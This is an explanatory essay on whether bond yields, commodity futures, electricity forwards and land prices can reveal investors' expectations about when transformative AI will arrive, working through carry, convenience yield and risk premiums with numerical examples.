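# Which asset prices can carry information about when transformative AI will arrive

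## What a price must satisfy to say anything about AI timelines

What investors will pay for an asset depends on what they expect to happen before it pays off. If they expected artificial intelligence to make the world far richer, or to end it, within the lifetime of a bond or a share, that belief should affect the price today. Since 2023 several economists have tried to infer from market prices when such AI will arrive. This is hard because most prices respond to many things besides AI, and some hardly respond to AI at all.

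### Transformative AI and timelines

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than "artificial general intelligence" (a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can) or "superintelligence" (an intellect far beyond ours in virtually every domain). A system that greatly sped up scientific research could qualify even if it lacked many human abilities. This looser definition suits the study of prices because investors care about what AI does to their wealth and survival, and much less about whether it resembles a human mind.

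*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, particularly through consumption or the risk of extinction. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) sets the threshold at growth in world output above 30% a year in the good case and human extinction in the bad one. Transformative AI is therefore AI that greatly and lastingly changes living standards, either by speeding up economic growth or by causing a catastrophe as large as extinction. The threshold matters when interpreting a price, because evidence that investors do not expect 30% growth is not evidence that they do not expect 5%.

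A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives. People often quote only the median, which omits how the probability is spread around it. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, as Chow and colleagues summarise it, had a median of 2050, with a 10% chance of arrival before 2030 and a 20% chance of arrival after 2100. Cotra moved the median to 2040 two years later. An asset that pays off in ten years can reflect only the first ten years of the distribution, and two forecasters who share a median may disagree widely about those years.

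### Why anyone would look to prices

The obvious alternative to using market prices is to survey people. Karnofsky looked at the expert surveys available in 2016 and concluded that respondents were mostly answering off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could investigate. Traders have a stronger reason to think carefully, because they lose money when they are wrong. A market price also combines the beliefs of many people, including some who would never fill in a survey, and gives more weight to those who trade more.

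Asset prices can sometimes reveal a secret. In an earlier essay on the same subject, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describe how Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, used share prices to identify the material in the hydrogen bomb. After the 1954 tests, he noticed that lithium producers' shares had risen 461% while those of firms producing radioactive metals had stayed flat. He correctly named lithium in a paper that RAND's leadership suppressed. This was an easier case than AI because somebody already knew what was in the bomb, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive.

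The general claim behind such stories is the efficient-market hypothesis. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, quote the economist Eugene Fama's 1970 wording of it, that prices "fully reflect" available information. Traders who learn that an asset will be worth more compete to buy it until the price has caught up. The hypothesis allows prices to be wrong, so long as nobody can systematically profit from public information. It also can't be tested alone, because any test needs a model of what the price should have been, as Fama explains to Walker in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*.

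One commenter on the essay by Chow and colleagues objected that prices only aggregate what traders think, so if no trader has a probability for transformative AI in mind, no price can contain one. This seems right about what prices can contain, but whether traders really ignore AI is more contested.

Having money at stake is not enough either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the more than $300 billion a year that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were putting into AI infrastructure as "skin in the game". It adds that firms may spend because falling behind a rival would be catastrophic, whatever they believe about dates. A company that is sure of transformative AI by 2030 could therefore spend the same amount as one that only fears its competitors.

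### Spot, futures and bond prices

The spot price of a good is its price for delivery now. A futures price is agreed now for delivery, or settlement in cash, at a later date. A forward price is the equivalent in a private contract, and the forward curve shows today's futures or forward prices by delivery date. Suppose a buyer agrees today to pay $10,500 for a tonne of copper in a year's time. The buyer gains $1,500 if copper then trades at $12,000 and loses $1,500 if it trades at $9,000. Anyone who expects copper to trade above $10,500 in a year has a reason to buy the contract, and their buying pushes the futures price up.

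A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The simplest kind, a zero-coupon bond, pays one fixed sum on one date. Its yield is the annual return to someone who buys it now and holds it to the end: for a bond that costs P today and pays 1 in h years,

yield = P^(−1/h) − 1.

A promise of $100 in thirty years costs about $55 at a yield of 2% and about $41 at 3%. Prices and yields always move in opposite directions, and over thirty years a small change in yield means a large change in price. Ordinary Treasury bonds pay fixed dollar amounts, which inflation may erode. Inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) adjust their payments to the consumer price index, so their yield is a real yield, the return after inflation.

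### The pricing equation

One formula covers copper contracts, bonds and shares alike:

price = E[discount factor × payoff],

where E stands for the average over possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, derives it from an ordinary choice. An investor who buys a little more of an asset gives up some consumption today and gets some back later. If the later gain is worth more than the sacrifice, the investor should buy more; if less, sell. Trading stops when the two are equal:

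price × u′(consumption now) = E[β × u′(consumption later) × payoff].

Here u′ is marginal utility, the benefit of one extra unit of consumption, which shrinks as people grow richer. β, usually a little below 1, reflects impatience. Dividing both sides by u′(consumption now) gives the pricing equation, with a discount factor of β × u′(later) / u′(now). The discount factor is the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state, and it is higher in states where people are poorer.

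In a made-up example, two futures are equally likely in ten years. Either AI has made everyone rich or life has gone on as usual. The discount factor is 0.4 in the rich future and 0.8 in the ordinary one. A ticket that pays $100 only in the rich future costs 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = $20. A ticket that pays $100 only in the ordinary future costs $40. Both have an expected payoff of $50, but the second sells for twice as much because $100 matters less to people who are already rich.

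In the extreme case of extinction, Andrews and Farboodi point out that the discount factor afterward should be zero, because human investors presumably place no value on payments that nobody is alive to receive. A ticket that paid out only after extinction would therefore be worth nothing, however likely extinction was. Investors who fear extinction can act on that fear only by paying less for everything that pays off later.

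### Forecast, carry and risk premium

The same equation can be rearranged to show what a price is made of. In Cochrane's version,

price = expected payoff / (1 + riskless interest rate) + risk correction.

The correction is the covariance of the payoff with the discount factor, and it is negative for an asset that pays most when people are rich. In the example above, a certain $100 costs $20 + $40 = $60, so a certain $50 would cost $30. The ticket for the rich future has an expected payoff of $50 but sells for $20, so its risk correction is −$10. Cochrane (2007) describes the resulting risk premiums as payment for the tendency of assets to do badly in bad economic times.

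Interest is one part of carry, the net cost of holding something until a later date. For a physical good, carry also includes storage, minus the convenience yield, which is the benefit of having the stock at hand. Suppose copper costs $10,000 a tonne today, and that holding a tonne for a year costs $400 in interest and $200 in storage but saves a manufacturer $100 in avoided delays. Carry is $500, and the one-year futures price should be about $10,500, because traders can buy copper, store it and sell it forward whenever the gap grows wider than that. The $500 contains no forecast of scarcity. If speculators also require an expected profit of $300 for bearing the risk that copper falls, the price they actually expect in a year is $10,800:

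expected future price = futures price + risk premium = spot price + carry + risk premium.

Anyone who read the futures price as a plain forecast would be off by $300. An expected shortage of a storable metal tends to raise spot and futures prices together, so it would be wrong to treat the gap between them as news of a coming shortage.

### Four questions to ask of any asset

1. Does it pay off late enough to cover the dates at issue?
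2. Does AI's arrival change the payoff, or what investors would give for that payoff, in a known direction?
3. Can an analyst separate the forecast from carry?
4. Can an analyst separate the forecast from the risk premium?

The order saves work. An asset that fails on dates or direction is useless for the purpose however cleverly someone models its carry.

Bond prices are the easiest to tie to particular years because a bond has a known final payment. A share has no such endpoint, since its payoff over the next year is the dividend plus next year's price, which depends in turn on the year after, and so on. Share prices therefore reflect expectations far enough into the future, but they do not show which years investors have in mind. Short horizons have a different problem, which Chow and colleagues stress. Over a business cycle, high real interest rates tend to depress growth, while over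 decades, high growth tends to raise real rates. A change in a short-term rate can therefore reflect the negative short-run relationship between rates and growth instead of the positive long-run one.

The prospect of transformative AI could push share prices up or down. Rapid growth could raise a company's profits, but it would also raise the rate at which investors discount those profits, and the prospect of extinction would lower the share's value. Chow and colleagues conclude that the net effect is ambiguous without assumptions about the size of each effect. Andrews and Farboodi study bonds because a riskless bond's payoff is fixed, so any change in its price must come from the discount factor.

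Carry is easy to remove when its parts are visible, as interest and warehouse fees are. Convenience yield is harder to remove because it has no posted price. The risk premium is usually the hardest, and AI makes it harder still. Transformative AI would make investors much richer or much worse off than they are now, so the discount factor in those futures may be very far from its usual value. In the ticket example, dividing $20 by $60 would put the probability of the rich future at one in three, when it was actually one in two.

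### A three-month bill and a thirty-year bond

A three-month Treasury bill, which is a loan to the US government, matures too soon to help answer any question about AI in 2030 or 2040. Even an investor who sees a 10% chance of transformative AI in the next twelve months would put less than 3% on the next three. If AI arrives in month four, the investor already has the money back and can lend it again at the new rate. The bill's yield mostly tracks the Federal Reserve's policy rate.

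A 30-year inflation-protected Treasury bought now runs to 2056, so it passes, but an early arrival would raise its yield far more than a late one. If the real interest rate were 2% a year before transformative AI and 10% after, and investors knew the date, arrival in five years would put the 30-year yield at about 8.6%, while arrival in twenty-five years would put it at only 3.3%. The bond's term may also extend beyond the period traders think about. Another commenter on the essay by Chow and colleagues guessed that a fair number of market participants have some estimate for AI within five or ten years, but that basically none have one for thirty.

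Researchers disagree about whether the prospect of transformative AI raises or lowers interest rates. Chow and colleagues argue that real yields rise whether people expect riches or extinction, because either prospect gives them less reason to save. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the riskless rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi's explanation of the mechanism is that AI may shift wealth towards people who own risky assets and leave the people who price safe bonds worse off. Anyone who reads bond yields as a sign of transformative AI must therefore be prepared to defend one model over the other.

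Carry is less of a problem for bonds. They have no storage costs, and the interest that an analyst has to remove from a copper price is what the analyst wants to measure in a bond yield. The risk premium is harder to remove. Investors want extra yield for holding one long bond instead of a series of short ones (the term premium), and more if the bond is hard to sell quickly (a liquidity premium). Both premiums change over time. In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) use four statistical models to estimate, from TIPS yields, the average short-term real rate that investors expect between five and ten years ahead. They use four because they consider uncertainty about the right model a serious challenge.

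These premiums can be large enough to mislead. During 2022 the 30-year real yield rose from −0.4% to 1.6%, and ChatGPT came out that November. Chow and colleagues thought it much more plausible that inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy had raised short-term real rates and the risk premium on long-term ones. Someone looking only at the yield could easily have mistaken the rise for a sudden expectation of transformative AI among investors.

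## Removing carry: storable goods, perishable goods and land

Carry on a bond is just interest, but goods have to be stored, and some spoil. Traders can hold a storable good from one year to the next, which ties its price today to its price later, while a perishable good's prices in the two years can move independently. An analyst hoping to find a forecast about AI in commodity prices therefore has to look in a different place for each kind of good.

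### The cash-and-carry trade

Suppose gold costs $4,000 an ounce, interest is 4% a year, and a vault charges 0.2% of the gold's value. A trader borrows $4,000, buys an ounce, stores it in the vault and sells a one-year futures contract on the same day. A year later the trader owes about $4,163 to the lender and $8 to the vault, or roughly $4,172. If the futures price was $4,250, the trader delivers the ounce, collects $4,250 and keeps $78, without needing to predict the price of gold. Other traders will copy the trade, and their buying will push the spot price up while their selling pushes the futures price down, until the profit is gone.

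The trade also works in reverse. If the futures price were $4,100, someone who already owned an ounce could sell it today, lend out the $4,000, save the vault fee and buy the ounce back through the futures contract. The owner would end the year with the same gold and $72 extra. Both trades are unprofitable only when the futures price is about $4,172.

In general,

F = S × e^((r + u − y)T),

where F is the futures price, S the spot price, r the interest rate, u the yearly storage cost as a share of the price, y the convenience yield and T the number of years. The exponential is ordinary compound interest, added continuously. Reeve and Vigfusson (2011), in *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of Commodity Futures Prices*, derive a simple-interest version from the same pair of trades. For gold, y is close to zero, because few businesses grind to a halt for want of a gold bar. That leaves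 F = 4,000 × e^0.042, or $4,172.

The formula does not include a forecast of gold's price. If the interest rate rose to 5%, the futures price would rise to $4,214 even if nobody changed their mind about gold. Apart from a risk premium, $4,172 is still the price traders expect in a year, since they would not hold gold if they expected it to earn less than its carry. But they would expect the same percentage rise whatever they believed about AI. The slope of the gold curve gives the interest rate plus a vault fee, and Treasury bills already show the interest rate.

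### Where the forecast goes

Suppose spot gold is $4,000 and carry is 4.2% a year, so traders expect a price of about $4,935 in five years (again leaving out any risk premium). They then come to believe that AI-run mines will make gold much cheaper, and they halve their forecast to $2,467. Anyone who keeps an ounce for five years would now expect to lose money, so holders sell until the spot price falls to $2,000, where gold earns its carry again. The one-year futures price falls with it, to $2,086. That is 4.3% above spot, the same gap as before the news, so someone watching only the slope of the futures curve would see no change.

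Tomek (1996), in *Commodity Futures Prices as Forecasts*, repeats his and Roger Gray's 1970 observation that futures prices for storable crops reflect "no prophecy that is not reflected in the cash price". The forecast is in the level of the spot price, mixed with everything else that affects that level. To extract a forecast about AI from the gold price, an analyst would have to know what gold would cost if nobody had thought about AI, and no market provides that price.

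Greenspun (2026), in *If AI is useful why is gold gaining in value*, compared gold's rise with the S&P 500 index of large American companies and asked how gold's rise could be consistent with AI being useful. One reader replied that if robots built cars at a tenth of the price, people would be richer in real terms while carmakers' earnings and share prices fell. That objection is fair, but a simpler one is that gold also responds to inflation fears, wars and central-bank buying, so a change in its price relative to shares has too many possible causes to count as evidence about AI.

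The example above assumed that traders were sure of the date. It is more realistic to assume they think the event could happen in any given year. *Market Anticipations of Government Policies and the Price of Gold*, by Salant and Henderson, works out how such a belief affects the price of a storable good, using the case of a government auction of official gold reserves. The risk of an auction lowers the price at once, but it also makes the price rise faster for as long as no auction takes place, because holders need compensation for bearing the risk. If an event that would halve the price has a 10% chance of happening each year, holders of $4,000 gold still need an average of $4,172 next year. The price if the event doesn't happen therefore has to be X, where 0.9X + 0.1 × 0.5X = 4,172. X is about $4,392, a rise of almost 10%, while the futures price is still $4,172. An observer would see gold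 beat its futures price year after year and might well attribute this to a bull market, when the cause was fear of a collapse that had not yet happened.

### Convenience yield and low stocks

Firms will hold industrial goods, unlike gold, at an expected loss so as not to run out. Nicholas Kaldor introduced the idea of a convenience yield in 1939, and Cristiano and Paesani note that later writers generally credit him with starting what became the theory of storage. Holbrook Working, who studied the wheat trade, built the theory itself in the 1940s. Its main claim is that the gap between prices for two delivery dates equals the net cost of storing the good between those dates. Nobody quotes that cost directly, so Working had to infer it by subtracting one quoted price from the other, as Lautier (2008) explains. He did this for wheat from 1885 to 1933 and related the result to the amount in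 store. Michael Brennan refined the theory in 1958. When stocks are large, the later price exceeds the earlier one by roughly interest and warehouse fees. When stocks are small, the later price can be far lower, which traders call backwardation.

Gorton, Hayashi and Rouwenhorst (2007), in *The Fundamentals of Commodity Futures Returns*, checked this against records of physical stocks for 31 commodities between 1969 and 2006. They found that the convenience yield fell as inventories rose, and that the relationship was nonlinear.

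Low stocks matter so much because the reverse trade needs somebody with stock to spare. A gold owner can sell today and buy back later without inconvenience. A cable maker with only two weeks of copper left won't do that, however low the futures price. The futures price then has no floor, but it still has a ceiling, because anybody with credit and a warehouse can buy copper and sell it forward. Tomek's example is corn in May 1996, when a bushel cost $5 for immediate delivery but only about $3.60 for delivery in December. Traders knew that a harvest was coming, but nobody could use the new crop to meet demand in May.

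This asymmetry affects how expectations about AI can move a metal's price. If traders expect a shortage in 2030, they can buy copper now and store it, which raises the spot price. If they expect a glut in 2030, they can only sell what they have. If copper costs $10,000 a tonne and traders become convinced that it will cost $5,000 in two years, holders sell their surplus and the spot price dips. Once the surplus is gone, current supply and demand set the spot price again, perhaps back near $10,000, while the two-year futures price settles at around $5,000. Storage no longer ties the two prices together, so the futures curve now contains a forecast.

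The formula cannot show whether a futures curve slopes down because of a current shortage or an expected glut. With interest at 4% and storage at 1.6%, an analyst who solves for the convenience yield, y, gets about 40% a year, but this only restates the expected price fall. Nobody can observe y, so it is set to whatever makes the two sides of the equation match, and subtracting it from the slope always leaves zero. The analyst needs outside evidence, most obviously inventory data. It also helps to look at the distant futures price itself rather than its gap from the spot price. A strike at a Chilean mine and news of a future glut both make the curve slope down, but the strike raises the spot price and hardly changes the price for delivery in several years, while the news lowers the distant price and hardly changes the spot price.

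Oil in 2026 followed the strike pattern. After the Strait of Hormuz closed, futures prices rose much less than many people expected and the curve became steeply backwardated, which started an argument about whether traders were too relaxed. Haag, Hottman and Tinkham wrote *Revisiting the Forecasting Potential of Futures Prices* (2026) partly in response. Storage costs can make the curve slope just as steeply upward. Reeve and Vigfusson recall that in December 2008 oil cost about $40 a barrel on the spot market and more than $55 for delivery in a year. Ordinary tanks were nearly full, and traders were storing crude in tankers at sea, which costs much more.

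Economists still disagree about whether the convenience yield is real. Carter (1999), in *Commodity futures markets*, notes that Fama and French called the theory of storage "not controversial" in 1987 and did not foresee the dispute that followed. In 1989 Wright and Williams argued that the yield might be an illusion. Researchers had been comparing a whole country's stocks with prices at one terminal, so grain that seemed to be stored at a loss could have been in places where holding it made sense. With Donna Brennan, they later modelled wheat in Western Australia and found that, at properly measured local prices, nobody held stocks at a monetary loss. Pirrong complains that the name "theory of storage" is used for two different theories, one that relies on a convenience yield and another that needs only the fact that stocks can't fall below zero. Both camps would expect the futures curve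 to invert when stocks are low, but they would give different estimates of how much of the inversion to subtract before looking for beliefs about AI.

### Minerals in the ground

An unmined deposit is also a form of storage, and it costs very little. Its owner can dig up a tonne today and put the profit in the bank, or leave it in the ground until next year. The owner is indifferent between the two only if the profit on a tonne (its price minus the cost of extraction) grows at the rate of interest. The economist Harold Hotelling published this rule in 1931. Reeve and Vigfusson point out that the cash-and-carry relation reduces to Hotelling's rule when storage costs and convenience yield are both zero.

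If copper sells for $10,000 and costs $6,000 to extract, the profit is $4,000. At 4% interest, that profit has to be $4,160 next year. If costs don't change, the price must then be $10,160, a rise of 1.6%. If owners expected a larger rise, they would leave ore in the ground, which would reduce supply and raise the price now. If they expected a smaller one, they would dig faster.

Forecasts can therefore affect today's price through mining as well as storage, but slowly, because a mine already running at full capacity cannot double its output when its owner's forecast changes. Even a perfect account of Hotelling's rule would also leave the direction of the effect unclear. Expecting AI to make competing supply cheaper is a reason for the owner to sell early, but expecting it to make extraction cheaper is a reason to wait, if the ore is scarce enough to hold its price.

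### Goods that do not keep

Cut flowers are Reeve and Vigfusson's example of a good whose storage costs approach infinity. Nobody can buy roses in March to deliver them the following February, so neither half of the cash-and-carry trade is possible, and the price of roses in March carries no information about February. What remains is the relation from the pricing equation:

futures price = expected spot price − risk premium.

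The premium is negative when buyers pay for protection. Perishable goods have no carry to remove, so news about one year can move the forward price for that year without moving the prices for other years. A forward curve for a perishable good could in principle show a hump in 2031, which a gold curve could not. Electricity is largely perishable in this sense, and so is an hour of AI chip use, because nobody can save it for later.

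Futures prices for perishable goods can be poor forecasts, even though storage does not tie them to current prices. Working once suggested in passing that perishability makes price changes easier to predict, but Tomek disagrees. Potatoes and onions do not keep from one growing season to the next, so the spring price for autumn delivery can be a pure forecast. Tomek and Gray found that it had no predictive power. At planting time hardly anyone knew anything about how the autumn would differ from other autumns, and the futures price barely changed from year to year. Avraham Kamara's 1982 survey, as Carter summarises it, also found that futures prices were mostly inaccurate forecasts for goods that cannot be stored, and reliable for some that can.

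These results are consistent with the theory. The futures price of a perishable good can reflect a forecast, but only if traders have one. Power traders may know as little about prices in 2035 as potato traders know about prices in October.

### What Fama and French tested

Fama and French (1987), in *Commodity Futures Prices*, asked which futures prices contain forecasts and which contain premiums. They collected data on 21 commodities and started from the basis, the gap between futures and spot prices on the same day. For each commodity they ran a regression of the form

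later spot price − spot price now = a + b × (futures price − spot price now) + error.

If b is above zero, the basis helps predict how the spot price will change. If b is 1, a one-dollar wider basis goes with a one-dollar larger price rise, on average. A companion regression has the futures price minus the later spot price as its dependent variable. Its slope is 1 − b by arithmetic, so any part of the basis that does not forecast a price change must be a changing premium.

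They found forecast power for 10 of the 21 commodities and premiums that changed over time for five. They also found that the basis moved with interest rates and the seasons, as the theory of storage predicts. Carter adds that the convenience yield varied seasonally for most farm goods but not for metals.

Traders in the other eleven markets may have forecast well even though the test didn't detect it. When a good is cheap to store, arbitrage keeps the basis close to interest and fees, so the basis hardly moves and can't predict price changes. The year before, French had proposed comparing the variance of the basis with the variance of subsequent price changes. If the ratio is small, the basis can account for very little of those changes. Suppose a metal's price typically moves by 20% over the life of a contract while its basis varies by one percentage point. With 200 independent observations,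 the standard error of b is about 20/(1 × √200) = 1.4, which is too large to distinguish a perfect forecast from no forecast. If the basis varied by ten points, as it might for a good that is expensive to store, the standard error would be 0.14. French therefore expected metals to show less forecast power than crops with a yearly harvest.

Later studies mostly support him. *The Predictive Content of Commodity Futures* (Chinn and Coibion, 2014) used prices from 1990 to 2012 and found that futures for precious and base metals rarely beat a random walk, which predicts that the price will stay the same. Energy and farm futures did better. The gold basis accounted for 9% of gold price changes over the following twelve months. Adding the natural-gas basis raised the figure to 18%, which suggests that the gold futures curve did not already contain all the useful information. The study also found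 that futures of every kind had become less informative since the early 2000s. *Commodity futures prices* (Brooks, Prokopczuk and Wu, 2013) repeated Fama and French's exercise with attention to changes over time. It found stronger forecast power than earlier studies had, and this power was stable across different economic conditions.

Oil is an intermediate case because it can be stored, but only at some expense. Alquist and Kilian (2010), in *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?*, concluded that oil futures tend to be less accurate than a no-change forecast, and attributed this to fluctuations in the convenience yield. Haag and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by sorting monthly prices for 12 commodities, from 2005 onward, by how far futures were from spot. When futures were 5% to 15% away from spot, their typical error was only 3% or 4% smaller than that of a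 random walk. It was 30% smaller when futures were at least 15% below spot, and 26% smaller when they were at least 15% above. These figures are medians across commodities and contract lengths. Futures thus forecast better when arbitrage is difficult, as one would expect from the theory.

Even then the forecasts are not very good. Haag and colleagues found that Brent oil futures had larger forecast errors when the curve was steeper, because steep curves occur in wars and supply crises. The oil curve sloped down between 2003 and 2005, which Reeve and Vigfusson interpret as traders mistaking a permanent price rise for a temporary one. Tomek describes how the corn market in the summer of 1995 seriously underestimated the price for the following May. Corn for immediate delivery cost between $2.64 and $2.95 a bushel that summer and about $5.00 in May. He does not regard this as evidence of inefficiency.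 Even the best available forecast can be poor when a lot can happen before the delivery date.

All of these tests cover horizons of about a year at most. Nobody has a comparable record for prices ten years ahead, which is the range that matters for most AI timelines.

### Copper and electricity as long-range signals

The London Metal Exchange lists copper contracts for delivery up to about ten years ahead, long enough to cover a good part of many people's AI timelines, but trading is heavily concentrated in the nearer dates. Haag and colleagues warn that the market in distant futures can be too thin for prices to reflect all the relevant information, and a price at which few people trade may be little more than the exchange's own extrapolation from nearer ones.

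Copper is cheap to store. Reeve and Vigfusson calculated from the exchange's maximum warehouse charges that a year's storage cost about 1.6% of the metal's price, compared with 0.7% for nickel, which is worth more per tonne. Between 1990 and 2010, the price of copper for delivery in fifteen months was within 5% of the spot price 45% of the time. For nickel the figure was 73%, and for natural gas, which needs special equipment or an underground cavern, it was only 24% on a twelve-month contract. Copper prices for earlier delivery have been even closer to spot. In the data Haag and colleagues used, three-month and six-month copper futures were never more than 5% away from spot in about twenty years. When copper futures do differ more from spot, it is usually because low stocks have pushed them below it, though rarely to less than 75% of the spot price.

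It would be interesting if the price of copper for distant delivery were well below spot while warehouses were full, but this gap would be an arbitrage opportunity, so it is unlikely to last. Even if copper prices could otherwise carry information about when transformative AI will arrive, the direction of the effect is unclear. Demand from data centres and power lines would raise the price in the years before transformative AI, while automated mining or a substitute material might lower it afterwards.

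Carry is less of a problem for electricity. Batteries typically shift power by hours and reservoirs by months, so no one can buy electricity this year to sell in 2031. The price of a power contract for 2031 is therefore close to an expected price less a risk premium, which in this market can be positive or negative. Exchanges in Europe and the United States list contracts several years out, in some places as many as ten, but as with copper, most of the trading is in the first few years. A power price for the year after next may contain a real forecast, but only for that year.

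An electricity forward curve also reflects expected demand from data centres, fuel costs, weather and new power stations. Forecasting these is different from forecasting transformative AI, because companies could fill the grid with data centres and still produce something useful but unspectacular. In the longer run, some people expect AI to make energy cheap. The LessWrong post *Why real estate is the only investment that matters* predicts that artificial general intelligence will bring fusion power and greatly reduce energy costs. A trader who agreed would want to buy electricity for the build-out years and sell it for the years after, and would have to know when the build-out would end. A forward curve that showed a peak followed by a collapse, with no other explanation, would be one of the more direct market signals of when transformative AI will arrive. Contracts with enough trading do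 not yet run far enough ahead to show this.

### Land

Land has no expiry date and does not spoil, and its storage costs are mostly taxes. It also pays its owner something every year, as rent, which does the job that the convenience yield does for copper. Suppose the next year's rent is 100, rents grow at a rate g and buyers discount them at a rate r. Adding up all future rents gives

price = 100/(1 + r) + 100(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + 100(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = 100/(r − g),

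as long as r is larger than g. With r at 5% and g at 2%, the price is 3,333. Rents more than twenty years away make up 56% of that, so land easily looks far enough ahead.

Suppose AI speeds up growth, so that interest rates rise to 15% and rents grow faster too. If rents grow at 13%, the price rises to 5,000. If they grow at 10%, it falls to 2,000. Both cases are economic booms beyond anything in history, and they differ by only three percentage points of rent growth. If rent growth and interest rates rose by the same amount, the price would not change. An analyst therefore can't tell whether AI will raise or lower land prices without knowing how much of the new wealth will go to landowners and how far interest rates will rise. Chow and colleagues used real interest rates rather than shares because of a similar ambiguity.

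Even if someone settled the sign, the date would still be a difficulty. The table gives today's price if buyers know that the economy will switch from the ordinary rates to the faster ones after a given number of years.

| Rates after the switch | Switch now | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 15%, g = 13% | 5,000 | 4,581 | 4,267 |
| r = 15%, g = 10% | 2,000 | 2,336 | 2,587 |

A price of 4,267 fits a certain switch in twenty years, but it fits equally well a 56% chance of a switch today and no chance of one later. Land has one price and almost no forward curve, so it cannot separate how likely people think AI is from when they expect it. Fear of extinction makes the price harder still to interpret. A 1% chance every year that all rents stop for good acts much like an extra percentage point on r, and it cuts the original 3,333 to about 2,500. Hope of a switch and fear of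 extinction could therefore offset each other and leave the price at 3,333.

People who recommend land as an investment for a world with advanced AI tend to argue that it will stay scarce. *Why real estate is the only investment that matters* reasons that robots and cheap energy will lower building costs while good locations remain limited, so prime property, farmland and sites with valuable minerals should rise in value. *The Ultimate Scarcity*, an online essay, describes three stages: rising interest rates and mild automation, then turmoil as artificial general intelligence arrives, and finally a world in which AI does almost everything and land is the bottleneck. The essay expects land to become more expensive even as the houses on it get cheaper, though it acknowledges that heavy land taxes, a universal basic income or the settlement of space could change this outcome.

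In the staged version, rising interest rates first put downward pressure on land prices, and prices rise later. In the formula, r rises before g does. A fall in land prices could therefore be a sign that transformative AI is getting closer, even for someone who expects land to be the best asset to own in the end.

Some people doubt that scarce assets are the best investment. One reply to *Why real estate is the only investment that matters* imagines world output growing a hundredfold in a few years while the population grows by 5%, and asks why anybody would choose farmland over shares. People a hundred times richer do not eat a hundred times as much. Another reply predicts that some mineral rights will rise a lot but adds that the market has probably priced this in already. That may be right, in which case their prices reflect a forecast, but nobody has shown how to separate it from expectations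 about ordinary demand. In another LessWrong discussion, *Which investments for aligned AI outcomes*, a contributor points out that land has gained value because the people who need it became more productive and could bid more for it. If human labour loses its value, land might lose value too. But the owners of the AI systems would presumably still want land and could outbid everyone else. Someone else there expects money to be largely obsolete in the futures where humanity survives, in which case a buyer today should care little about what the land will later sell for.

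The historical record partly contradicts the scarcity argument. Hirano and Toda (2024), in *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation*, observe that land-intensive industries have been shrinking as a share of employment and output. Rents on land used in production have become less important as economies have grown, yet more than half of household wealth in major countries is real estate. They explain this with a model in which productivity grows at different rates across sectors and, under certain conditions, land costs more than the present value of its future rents because people will pay extra for a store of wealth. Rapid AI progress that bypassed farming and housing would be a strong case of unbalanced growth. If Hirano and Toda's conditions held, rent/(r − g) would understate the price of land, and an analyst who inferred expected rents from that price would mistake some of the overvaluation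 for a forecast of higher rents.

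## Removing the risk premium: from a price to a probability

Once an analyst has removed carry, a price still combines a forecast with a payment for bearing risk. Suppose a contract costs 8 cents and pays $1 in 2035 if transformative AI has arrived by then, and nothing otherwise. A safe bond that pays $1 on the same date costs 80 cents. Dividing the first price by the second removes interest and leaves 10 cents. Depending on the risk premium, traders could believe that the chance of transformative AI by 2035 is 4%, 10% or 25%.

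### What a dollar is worth after AI arrives

Let p be the probability that traders give to arrival by 2035. Let a be the discount factor in futures where AI has arrived, and b the discount factor in futures where it hasn't. By the pricing equation, the contract costs p × a and the safe bond costs p × a + (1 − p) × b. If q is the first divided by the second, then

q / (1 − q) = k × p / (1 − p), where k = a / b.

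The odds implied by the price are the odds traders believe multiplied by k, the value of a dollar if AI has arrived divided by its value if AI has not. A price of 10 cents implies odds of 1 to 9. If k is 1/3, traders believe the odds are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. If k is 1, they believe the probability is 10%. If k is 3, they believe the odds are 1 to 27, a probability of about 3.6%. The table gives the same calculation for two other prices.

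| Price after removing interest | k = 1/3 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 5.8% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 10 cents | 25% | 10% | 3.6% |
| 30 cents | 56% | 30% | 12.5% |

Economists call q the risk-neutral probability because it would equal p if investors did not mind risk. They often call p the true probability, although it is only what traders believe. The Minneapolis Fed's *Market-Based Probabilities* recommends q to policymakers because q includes how much households would value money in each possible future. For example, the Minneapolis Fed infers from market prices that investors value resources more after a large fall in real estate prices than after a large rise. This weighting makes q useful to someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for a crash. A forecaster wants p, which can't be worked out from q without knowing k.

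k is below one if investors expect to be richer once AI arrives. A common assumption is that marginal utility equals consumption raised to the power −γ, where γ measures aversion to risk. If AI triples investors' consumption and γ is 1, k is 1/3. World output growing at 30% a year, the threshold that Chow and colleagues use, would more than triple in five years, so this is not an extreme case. With γ at 2, k falls to 1/9, and a 10-cent price then implies a probability of 50%. If consumption rises tenfold, k is 1/100 and the implied probability is 92%. A fairly modest disagreement about γ therefore matters more than most disagreements about AI.

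k is above one if investors expect AI to cost them their work or their wealth. With γ at 2, a fall of 42% in consumption is enough to make k equal to 3. People in that position would gladly overpay for an asset that pays off when AI arrives, and some may buy AI shares as insurance for this reason.

The k in a market price is the k of the people who trade. A programmer who expects to lose a salary and a founder who expects to gain a fortune could both benefit if the founder sold the contract to the programmer. With enough such trades, their values of k would converge. But most people who live on wages own few financial assets, so the price may mostly reflect how owners of capital expect to fare.

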